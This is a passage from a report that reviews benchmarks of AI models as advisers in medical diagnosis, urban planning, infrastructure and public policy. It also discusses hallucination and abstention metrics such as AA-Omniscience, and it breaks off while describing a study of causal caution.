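A Microsoft spokesperson, quoted in Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026), replied that accuracy gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical ceiling, and that the panel is meant to balance accuracy against cost. The first point can't be the whole explanation for GPT-5's small gain on the NEJM cases, since GPT-5.5 with the panel scored about four points higher. The second point has more support. GPT-5 alone cost an estimated $8,400 per case. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex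 cases in simulation*, the panel cut that by about $3,000, although it saved nothing noticeable on emergency cases.

Microsoft also says that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests. This claim is harder to interpret, because the saving depends on which settings one compares with which doctors. In the 2025 version, the doctors' tests cost $2,963 per case, which was less than MAI-DxO's tests cost with no budget ($4,735) but more than they cost with a tight one. These figures are also estimates from an American price list, not a hospital's actual bills.

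### OpenAI's o1 models against doctors

In another *Science* paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested models without any panel. They ran five experiments with OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and a sixth on real emergency records with its successor, o1, and the older GPT-4o.

The first experiment gave o1-preview 143 NEJM cases from 2021 to 2024, supplying each write-up all at once. The correct diagnosis came first on the model's list in 52% of cases and appeared somewhere on the list in 78.3%. If diagnoses that were very close or potentially helpful also count, the figure rises to 97.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable with MAI-DxO's 83.2%, because MAI-DxO had to commit to one diagnosis but could order the test that would confirm it. For 136 of the cases, Brodeur and colleagues also asked o1-preview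 which test should come next. Two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of these cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

For the next four experiments, the team gave o1-preview cases that doctors had already worked through in earlier studies:

- On 20 teaching cases, graders scored how well each participant had set out the reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still in training, on 16 of 72.
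- On five cases about what to do next for the patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources.
- On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, the medians were 97% and 74%. With so few cases, this difference was not statistically significant.
- On five primary care cases, the task was to estimate how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4, and the estimates of the 553 human practitioners varied much more.

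The most worrying result concerns "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous enough that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely. In the teaching cases, the model listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. The evidence that the model is better than GPT-4 or doctors at listing these diagnoses is therefore weak.

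The emergency experiment is the strongest part of the paper. The team randomly selected 76 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used the text of their records from three points: at triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency; after the emergency doctor had seen them; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The two models and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at each point. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table gives the share of patients whose list included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

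| Point in care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At that point o1 found the diagnosis for 51 patients and the better of the two doctors found it for 42. By admission the figures were 62 and 60, a smaller gap than the one between the two doctors. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two points. Two doctors are also a small sample, and both were specialists in internal medicine, who don't normally work at the triage desk.

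### Hard cases and lone generalists

An obvious objection to Microsoft's comparison is that it asked family doctors and hospital generalists, each working alone, to solve cases that normally go to specialists or whole teams. Nori and colleagues conceded in 2025 that real generalists might refer such patients. But they argued that no single doctor can be expected to master all of medicine, and asked whether an AI system should be compared with an individual physician or an entire hospital. King responded in Punto Informatico that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply.

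Both answers are reasonable for a remote clinic with one doctor and no specialist within reach. The 36.1% is roughly the alternative there, but not in a big teaching hospital. The INTERNIST-1 study gives a rough idea of what specialists can do: its hospital clinicians were right in 65% of cases and its experts in 81%. Those cases were different, and the doctors had much more information than two sentences and a chat box, but a fair comparison with a team would probably still be much closer than 83 to 36. The doctors in the 2025 test also spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, which is very little for cases difficult enough to be published.

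None of the patients in the benchmark's NEJM cases turns out to be healthy or to have a harmless complaint, and most have an unusual condition. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore could not measure false positives, or how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have.

The rate of false alarms could easily decide whether such an adviser is useful in a family practice. Suppose 1,000 people see their doctor because they are tired, and five of them have a serious disease. An adviser that names the disease in 83% of sick patients will find about four of the five. If it also suggests a serious disease to 10% of the other 995, about 100 people will go for tests they didn't need. The 83% comes from tests like these, but the 10% is invented because the real figure can't be estimated from the NEJM cases.

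### Invented findings and doubtful answers

The emergency cases were meant to be more ordinary, and in some ways they are. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli et al., 2023). The 76 patients in the o1 study came from the same hospital, so the two sets of emergency results don't show that the models would do as well elsewhere.

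Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains how Microsoft selected the cases. Of the 488 records, 325 were for the published tests and 163 for development. All the patients had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and all were later admitted, but none went straight to intensive care. The set therefore omits patients whom a doctor could safely send home and some of the sickest.

When a record has no answer to a question, the gatekeeper can again make one up. This could help the test-taker even if no reply gives away the diagnosis. Real test results are often borderline or misleading, but a model that has read the final diagnosis may invent a typical textbook result. In 2025 the gatekeeper and the best diagnosing model also came from the same company, and may have learned similar ideas of what each disease looks like. Human participants got their findings from the same gatekeeper, but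 wouldn't necessarily share those ideas. The doctors' review of 508 replies makes outright leaks unlikely, but the doctors could not check invented results against the patient because nobody had done those tests.

The reference answers also contain errors. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed diagnoses are wrong equally often, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82%, unless it repeated the mistakes in the records. That could happen if a gatekeeper working from a file with the wrong diagnosis invented findings that point to it. The best systems scored between 80% and 85%, so they may already be close to the highest score this test allows. This would fit with Microsoft's remark about a ceiling and with the panel's failure to add anything on these cases. But wrong reference answers would have lowered the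 doctors' scores too, and they can't explain a gap of 33 points.

Models may also have seen some NEJM cases during training. To check for this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff and found 79.8% (87 of 109) before and 73.5% (25 of 34) after. The difference could be due to chance, but the later group was too small to rule out a modest effect. The unpublished cases are better evidence against memorization, although there were only six. A set of cases that ends in 2025 offers less protection against memorization for GPT-5.5, released in 2026, than it did for o3. Infobae reports that Microsoft plans to release the benchmark so that other researchers can repeat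 or challenge the results. That would help with most of these questions but make memorization harder to exclude in later models.

### What a written case leaves out

All these tests used text. A doctor in an emergency department can hear that a patient is struggling to breathe and see that he has turned gray, but in a written case someone else has already noticed these signs and put them into words. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to both the humans and the models in their study, and cite earlier work suggesting that models reason less well about images and other non-text information. They add that many benchmarks rely on clinicians to clean up the cases, which may make AI look better than it would with messy data. In response to that concern, they point to their emergency experiment, in which the models worked from unedited records and still did well. Even there,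 staff had already examined the patients and written the notes.

Tests on written cases may also fail to show how a model handles ambiguous evidence. Brodeur and colleagues found strong performance at triage, when very little information was available. According to M3 Global Research, another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, found that models tended to settle on one diagnosis too early when several were possible, and concluded that they were not ready to make clinical decisions on their own. Both findings can be true, because a list of five diagnoses gets full credit for including the right one, whether or not the model would have kept considering the others.

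The results are good evidence that a strong LLM, given a good description of a sick patient, can propose the right diagnosis more often than a generalist working alone. This held in tests that used blinded graders, unpublished cases or raw hospital records, and the models in the April study were already old when it was published. That is enough to take an AI's differential diagnosis seriously as a second opinion. The evidence about treatment is weaker, and the largest lead over doctors there comes from only five cases. The results also give no reason to think that a doctor can safely ignore a disease missing from the AI's list.

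These tests don't show whether patients do better. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, points out that studies built on simulated vignettes don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Brodeur and colleagues call their emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with who needs treatment immediately, who needs a bed and who can go home. Google has already tried its diagnostic system AMIE with real patients, and Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess. Inc. Russia reports that consenting patients in that study will go through normal care while MAI-DxO makes its own recommendations.

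For the woman with the three-week fever and the new heart murmur, the benchmark scores only the diagnosis, so a model that names an infected heart valve gets the case right. Her doctor still has to take blood cultures before the first antibiotic makes them harder to interpret, find out whether she is allergic to penicillin, and decide with her and a surgeon whether valve surgery can wait.

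## Tests of AI on city planning, infrastructure and policy questions

The diagnosis tests worked because doctors eventually found out what was wrong with each patient. A city plan takes decades to judge, and the city can't go back and try a different one. Even two full primary schools wouldn't show that the official's adviser had forecast well, because families may have moved to the area because of the schools. A sewer main takes even longer, since nobody will learn that it is too narrow until a big enough storm comes, perhaps in thirty years.

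Experts also disagree about what a plan is for. Two planners who accept the same forecasts may rate the same plan 5 and 2 out of 5 because one worries most about flooding and the other about rents. The average, 3.5, describes neither opinion. This disagreement is part of what Rittel and Webber meant by wicked problems, and it makes AI advice hard to grade. *Reasoning Is All You Need for Urban Planning AI*, a November 2025 position paper by Yang, Li and Biljecki, lists as an open problem how to test a system's reasoning when the right answer depends on values.

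Testers therefore measure something easier and hope that it goes along with good planning.

| What testers use | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions | The system knows the theory, terms and rules that planners must know | Whether it can apply them to a real site |
| Expert ratings | Experienced people find the answer sensible | Whether the plan would work, and whose priorities the raters applied |
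| Simulators | The plan does well in a computer model of a city or an economy | Whether real people behave like the simulated ones |
| Agreement with existing plans | The system reaches the same conclusions as professionals | Whether those conclusions were any good |

According to *POLIS-Bench* (2025), a system called the AI Economist designed tax policies that improved social welfare more in simulation than those from traditional economic models. A simulator can give a precise score for a policy that nobody has tried, but this result depends on how the simulated workers respond to taxes and how the programmers defined welfare.

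### Planning exams

*UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 300 multiple-choice questions from China's 2022 qualifying exam for urban planners. The exam has three subjects: principles of planning, knowledge from related fields such as transport and economics, and management and regulations. Candidates need 60% in each subject, and about 10% pass each year. One model, Alibaba's Qwen2-70B, passed all three subjects, with 62%, 71% and 64%. The 25 models averaged 38% on principles, 44% on related fields and 35% on management and regulations.

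These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Zheng and colleagues took whichever option a model rated most probable, without letting it reason first. When they had GPT-4o-mini work step by step, its score on related fields rose from 37% to 65%, and when they let it consult textbooks and past exams instead, it rose to 64%. The published table gives Llama 3.1 70B the same scores, apart from rounding, as the much smaller Llama 3 8B in every column, probably because of a copying mistake.

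The trouble with regulations may last longer, because the permits a builder needs differ between Shanghai and Chicago, even though the principles of land use are similar. On regulations, the models trained mainly on English text averaged 27%, compared with 46% for the Chinese models. The gaps in the other two subjects were much smaller.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, present a broader test called UPBench, which has a Chinese and an American version of 405 questions each. The team drew on the Chinese exam, preparation materials for the American planners' certificate, and university courses. When they adapted Chinese questions for the American version, they replaced Chinese institutions with their nearest American equivalents. For example, China's sequence of planning permits became steps such as site plan approval and building permits.

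The questions cover four areas of knowledge (planning principles, related disciplines, governance and practice) and five levels of task. The table gives the average scores of the 25 models, with the Chinese and American versions combined.

| Level | What the question asks for | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understanding | Select all the correct statements | 55.3% |
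| Application | Use planning knowledge to solve a problem | 76.2% |
| Analysis | Judge whether a claim is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluation | Supply the right technical term for a description | 37.9% |

Deng and colleagues had expected scores to fall steadily from recall to evaluation. They conclude that models can recall facts and produce plausible analysis but have a poor grasp of how planning concepts relate to each other.

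The form of the questions could explain much of this pattern. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time will get all five right only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so "select all" questions are harder even when they test the same knowledge. On planning principles in the 2022 exam, Qwen2-70B correctly answered 70% of the questions with one correct option but only 30% of those with several. Deng and colleagues report that the drop remains after they allow for how difficult experts found each question. However, each level has its own type of question, so the test can't separate the effect of level from that of format.

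The analysis score overstates the model's ability, because random guessing would get about half of the true-or-false questions right. The evaluation score may be too low. Deng and colleagues consider this level the most direct test of practical wisdom, but one sample question tests vocabulary. The model reads about a city with several loosely connected centers and has to supply the name "multiple nuclei model".

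### Invented regulations

According to Deng and colleagues, the most frequent failure was "regulatory hallucination", in which a model produces a rule that doesn't exist but resembles real ones. Suppose the official asks how far a new clinic must be from a stream. The answer is 15 meters, with a citation to a section of the city's code, but the distance comes from another state and the section is about parking. Nothing in the answer looks wrong, so the official will discover the mistake only if she checks the code.

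UPBench gives little evidence of how often models invent rules. The paper's main example is a true-or-false statement that towns usually grow without clear planning guidance. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly called this false and cited Chinese policies on townships and rural areas. A tiny Qwen model wrongly called it true, but didn't invent a rule.

Deng and colleagues report that scores on governance questions fall from 93.3% for recall to 76.3% for application, and they attribute the fall to invented rules. But the average application score across all four areas is 76.2%, so the models applied rules about as well as they applied knowledge in the other areas.

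*PlanBench-V* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on planning maps, provides better evidence. The weakest models often cited plausible regulations that had no basis in the map. Those models were small or already old, so the problem may be rarer in current ones. It is still worth checking cited rules, because a check takes a planner a few minutes and a misplaced building is expensive to move.

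### Is planning judgment beyond AI?

Deng and colleagues report that the models made mistakes, and they also describe professional planning judgment as "for now and perhaps inherently, a distinctively human achievement". Their results don't support the suggestion that it is inherently human.

Most of the 25 models were small. Twenty-two were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ranged from half a billion to about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The other three were inexpensive commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the best commercial models would probably score higher.

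Some of these models did well even on the level that was supposed to be hardest. On the American evaluation questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 71.6%. The average of 37.9% is low partly because it includes models such as Gemma-7B, which scored 6.2% on the Chinese version. If those questions measure practical wisdom, a cheap model from 2025 already has a good deal of it. But the sample question suggests that they measure vocabulary, in which case the low average is not a measure of wisdom.

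The scores in the four areas of knowledge don't support the claim either. If judgment were the obstacle, models should do much worse on planning practice than on theory. Practice had the lowest score, 65.6%, but that was only 3.7 points below the best area, related disciplines. Governance, which Deng and colleagues also consider heavily dependent on practical wisdom, came second. Their earlier figures had put practice at 48.2%, about 24 points below the top area, and they kept their conclusion after correcting those figures in the paper.

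Some of the scores look like the result of grading faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97.5% on American recall questions but only 40.7% on Chinese ones, where the smallest Qwen model got 65.4%. Deng and colleagues suggest that Google trained the model mostly on English text, but it scored 84.0% on the Chinese analysis questions, which would be strange if it knew little about Chinese planning. The grading software may have failed to read some of the model's answers.

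This matters for another UPBench finding, that American models score on average 13.6 points higher on the American version than on the Chinese one. Three of the eight, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, have gaps of 24 to 44 points, while the other five average about three. Planning knowledge probably varies by country, as the 2022 exam suggests, but UPBench may greatly exaggerate the difference.

The paper also gives no scores for practicing planners on the same questions, so a low score can't show that models lack something people have. Many planners might also forget the name of the multiple nuclei model, for example.

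Deng and colleagues' best evidence comes from a panel of five planning academics and practitioners who read the models' answers. The panel found that the answers contained little about political feasibility or local obstacles and lacked what it called professional sense. This is a real weakness in advice, although missing information may explain part of it. A model can't plan around two landowners who refuse to share an access road if nobody has mentioned them, and neither could a newly hired planner.

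Deng and colleagues also criticize models for refusing to take sides. When asked about a zoning request that set the character of a neighborhood against affordable housing, the models listed the considerations and concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. That would be a failure in a planner whose job is to recommend something, but it is closer to a virtue in decision support, provided that the list is good, because the council makes the final judgment. Deng and colleagues also argue that planning decisions get their legitimacy from public deliberation. This is a good reason to leave the decision to people, but it doesn't depend on how accurate the models are.

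### Reading maps

Planners do much of their work on maps, which these exam questions don't test. Chen and colleagues collected 223 official planning maps, most of them from China and the United States, and wrote 1,629 questions about them. Some ask what a symbol means or whether two zones touch, and others ask which policies apply. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it up to 2 points.

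The team tested 11 models in 2025 and six newer ones in 2026 on the same 300 questions. The best score rose from 1.342 (GPT-4o) to 1.701 (Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus). Even the weakest 2026 model slightly outscored GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to judge plans and choose between them, but their scores suggest otherwise. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 1.710 on choosing between options, about the same as its overall score, and 1.619 on judging a plan's strengths and weaknesses. The newer models had also improved most at judging plans, from an average of 0.803 to 1.427. However, the whole collection has only 29 questions of these two kinds, all from the Chinese exam, so the scores can't show whether the conclusion is right.

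Some leading models were better at discussing a plan than at reading the map. GPT-5.4 scored 1.586 for judging plans but only 1.233 for recognizing what was on the map. *PlanGPT-VL* (2025) had already reported that general-purpose models often misidentified zones on crowded maps and described features that weren't there. This is dangerous for a council, because a model could make a sensible case for building a clinic on a site that it has placed on the wrong side of the flood boundary.

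Three graduate students in planning answered 40 of the questions, five of each type. Their average score was between 1.26 and 1.38, depending on which of four AI models graded them. Qwen3.6-Plus scored higher, at about 1.72 if each type of question counts equally, but students aren't experienced planners, and the two scores come from different sets of questions. Planners also produced the reference answers by correcting an older Qwen model's drafts, which may have favored answers in a similar style.

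The AI judges ranked the students' answers similarly overall. They agreed less about which types of question the students answered well, partly because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 applied quite different standards to questions about choosing between options. Using AI raters instead of human ones therefore doesn't remove the disagreement about what makes a good choice.

### Setting a road toll

Ying, Li and Yu (2024) came closer to an actual infrastructure decision in *Beyond Words*. They tested GPT-4 and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model small enough to run on a phone, first on general knowledge and then on a problem from Singapore.

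| Test | Number of questions | GPT-4 | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps and geographic data | 60 | 86% | 70% |
| The standard format for public transit timetables | 195 | 66% | 43% |
| MATSim, a traffic simulator | 120 | 81% | 72% |

The problem was how a change in the toll on a busy expressway would affect traffic. One method is to estimate the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in traffic for each 1% change in price. If a 10% higher toll reduces traffic by 3%, the elasticity is −0.3. A planner can apply that figure to other tolls. The second method simulates individual drivers, each of whom may switch to another road when the toll makes a trip too expensive.

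The models had to explain the steps of the analysis, say which data the planner would need, and write the code. Two transport experts rated how well each model understood the request and the data, and how useful its recommendations were. In the published version, Ying and colleagues give GPT-4 91% for this part. Phi-3-mini gave the slightly better explanation of how to estimate elasticity, but when the planner asked for published studies to compare the estimate with, Phi-3-mini included the play *Romeo and Juliet* in its references.

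This is useful evidence that an LLM could help an analyst with the work, and both models are now far behind the best ones. It does not show that the model would recommend the right toll, because the experts rated the method and the code, and nobody compared a prediction with traffic after a real toll change.

### Public policy

Researchers have measured the effects of many policies after governments introduced them, so testers can compare a model's answers with measured results rather than opinions. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), Yanjie He collected 40 such cases and asked four models what each policy had done. In one case, daycare centers began fining parents who picked up their children late, and lateness increased, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts.

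GPT-5.2 was right 96.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 74.7% and GPT-4.1 67.6%. On the daycare fines, the models together were right in only 39% of attempts. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer hardly helped, because the models tended to make the same mistakes each time.

The wording of the prompt affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. With a plain question, the four models averaged 80.8% accuracy. Asking them to think step by step raised this to 95.5%, while telling them they were experienced econometricians lowered it to 68.6%. Accuracy fell to 57.1% with the worst prompt, which mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. An official could easily mislead a model in a similar way by accident, by pasting a consultant's mistaken summary into her question.

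GPT-5.2 seems much harder to mislead in this way. Its 96.3% accuracy is an average across all five prompts, weighted equally, so even if all its errors came from the false-consensus prompt, it was right at least 81% of the time with that prompt.

However, the study didn't test forecasting. It deliberately used well-known cases that were probably in the models' training data, so a model might remember the result instead of working it out. Accuracy didn't depend on how often other researchers had cited the research behind a case, which is some evidence against simple recall. But all 40 cases were prominent, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well a model would predict the effects of a policy that nobody has studied, such as a new rent subsidy that a city is considering.

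*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compared AI recommendations with those of professionals, using 110 reports on care homes, foster care and child protection in Britain and the United States. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Command R+ and a small Llama model the evidence from each report and asked for a recommendation. One report, for example, found that officials were using a payment code as a catch-all, and its human authors recommended guidance for counties on recording the reason for each payment.

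Five experts with experience of government policy making rated 240 of the AI recommendations on whether they followed from the evidence and whether they matched the human version. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the models could pick out key issues and lessons, although the scoring methods gave conflicting results.

Matching the human version is a doubtful goal because Edwards and colleagues themselves say the usual process often produces poor recommendations, so a model could lose points for suggesting something better. The test also leaves out most of what makes policy difficult. People had already selected the relevant evidence, and neither the models nor the experts had to secure funding or find out whether the recommendation protected anyone.

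Most other tests cover tasks that come before a proposal. *PolicyLLM* (2026) measures how well models understand existing policies in China and the United States. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compared AI summaries of public opinion with reports by policy analysts and found many of the same main themes in both. Good results on such tasks justify using a model to prepare for a decision, but they don't show that it can tell a council what to build. Liu, Li and colleagues judged in their 2026 review, *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design*, that generative AI could not yet independently produce comprehensive plans that comply with regulations.

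### What a sound test would look like

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares an LLM's list of infrastructure needs with what a place later turned out to need. Such a test is possible, at least for the parts of a plan that involve forecasts.

Testers could choose 200 districts that were growing in 2014 and give the model only the information each planning department had at the time, such as building permits, birth rates and pipe capacity. The model would then forecast the number of pupils and the amount of sewage in 2024. Testers should compare its forecasts with the department's own and with those from a simple rule, such as continuing the growth of the previous five years. Suppose a district had 2,600 pupils in 2024, and the model had forecast 2,400, the department 2,900 and the simple rule 2,450. The model's error of 200 pupils would be smaller than the department's 300, but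 the simple rule's error would be smaller still, at 150.

Testers should score the list of needs separately. They could count how many projects on the model's list cities later had to add in a hurry, and how many would have stood half empty. The second count is needed because a model could catch every shortage by recommending a school, a clinic and a sewer everywhere.

The main danger in testing a model on past cases is that its training data may include the outcomes. The data for a model trained in 2026 could contain a 2021 local newspaper story about the district's overcrowded school. Removing place names would help, but an unusual river or factory could still identify the district. A safer method is to record forecasts now and check them later, perhaps after two years for school enrolment and three for bus passengers. The model will be out of date by then, but the results would show whether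 the tests on older data had overstated its accuracy.

The city's own decisions also affect the result. For example, a new school can attract families. Testers can partly account for this by telling the model what the city built and when, then asking it to predict what happened next. This measures how well the model predicts the effects of a plan, but it can't show whether a different plan would have been better.

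Legal requirements need to be checked separately from how a proposal weighs competing goals. Yang and colleagues describe planning as a search for the proposal that best meets a set of goals, weighted by the people affected, without breaking any fixed rules. A lawyer can check whether a proposal breaks the zoning code without judging the weights. To check the weighting, testers could give the model a council's stated priorities and see whether its ranking of proposals follows from them. They could also ask planners with different priorities to rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and publish each group's ratings separately.

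Road tolls would be a good first test, because traffic counts can show the effect of a new toll within weeks. Ying and colleagues already had a simulation of Singapore's whole road network. The missing step is to record the AI model's prediction before the toll changes.

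## Does reliability carry over from one field to another?

Suppose a hospital has used an AI adviser for a year and found its differential diagnoses very good, so the city council wants to ask the same system about sewers. The council wouldn't consult a cardiologist about sewers, because her license covers medicine and she would probably say she didn't know how wide a sewer main should be. An LLM has no license to mark where its competence ends, and it writes as fluently about sewers as about hearts. The council therefore needs to know whether skill in one field usually comes with skill in another, and whether the system will decline to answer when it doesn't know.

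### Guessing and declining

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test covers factual knowledge in six areas: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which rewards models for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). AA-Omniscience also deducts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

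That threshold is more suitable for a quiz than for medical decisions. If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an adviser should recommend a dose only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. It counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share of those on which the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partly correct answer:

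hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

In autumn 2026 this rate varied widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

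A more accurate model can have a much worse rate. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The same kind of arithmetic works for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54. For every 1,000 questions, the results come to roughly this:

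| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 680 | 586 |
| Wrong | 220 | 46 |
| Declined or partly correct | 100 | 368 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Share of right and wrong answers that were wrong | 24% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 got 94 more questions right but also gave 174 more wrong answers. The last row is the most useful one for a doctor or an official who has to decide whether to believe an answer. These questions are hard, so both models should make fewer errors on everyday ones.

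The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 300 incorrectly and declines 300, its rate is 50%, or 300 of the 600 questions it didn't get right. If the next version answers 800 correctly, answers 140 incorrectly and declines 60, its rate is 70%, or 140 of 200, even though it gives less than half as many wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have the best possible rate, 0%, but would be useless.

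Models have improved quickly on this test, but not steadily. In November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September, then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Between the two results, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, but this should hardly matter, because right answers don't count towards the rate. A council used to one version declining to answer when it should can't assume that the next version will do the same.

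The best model also depended on the field. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, found that models from three laboratories led in the six areas, and recommended choosing a model for its intended use rather than its general performance. Artificial Analysis still publishes results by area but scales them separately within each area, so the council can see which model is best at law, but not whether that model is worse at law than at health.

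### What a general score hides

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is partly because benchmarks tend to be limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. The staff tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles, and Epoch grades the results by the standard it applies to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, which had six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an average of 65%.

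In November, Hong (2026) reported on their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged no higher than its predecessor did in October, despite ranking higher on the index.

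Two models with the same average score can differ widely in a particular field. Suppose one model scores 70% in each of ten fields, while another scores 90% in five and 50% in the other five. Both average 70%. If sewers are one of the second model's weak fields, a city council asking about them will get much worse advice from it than from the first, and the average doesn't show this difference.

A buyer who relied on the index alone would have missed a large difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on at least one organization's work. But the 17-point gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is the better adviser in general. If the November round also had 11 tasks, two that Fable 5.2 did almost perfectly and GPT-6.2 Astra failed almost completely would account for the whole gap. Results on research and graphic design tasks may also be a poor guide to how well either model plans a district.

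One possible explanation is that some models are better than others at working out what the user wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at understanding what users want. This is his judgment, but many benchmarks would not reveal such a weakness. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional work and found their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, which leaves little to misunderstand. Officials' requests are rarely like that. An official who asks "What will the district need?" may want a full list, a low-cost one, or one that the council will accept before the election.

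Scores can also differ sharply between fields when the tasks are long. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. It has assignments of up to eight hours in eleven fields. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance example, the model has to search about 2,000 files for the facts about the purchase of a snack company. A model may know finance well and still score zero on such a task because it fails to find the right facts in the files. Good answers to short legal questions are therefore weak evidence that a model can review a city's contracts.

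Users who knew where these weak spots were could work around them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who used the model before its release, writes that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. A user who checks only for invented facts may therefore miss the flaws in a bad plan.

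### When the question asks for advice

A model that is careful about evidence when asked to analyze it can be careless about the same evidence when asked for advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested this for "causal caution", which means not claiming that one thing caused another when the evidence shows only that they occurred together.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with too little evidence to show that AI had caused the change it described. In one, companies that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Okumura gave every scenario to four models (two from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google) in two forms. In the academic form, Okumura asked for a logical examination of the data, and in the practical form, for advice that a manager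 could present at a meeting. Each model answered both forms of every scenario ten times, giving 480 answers.

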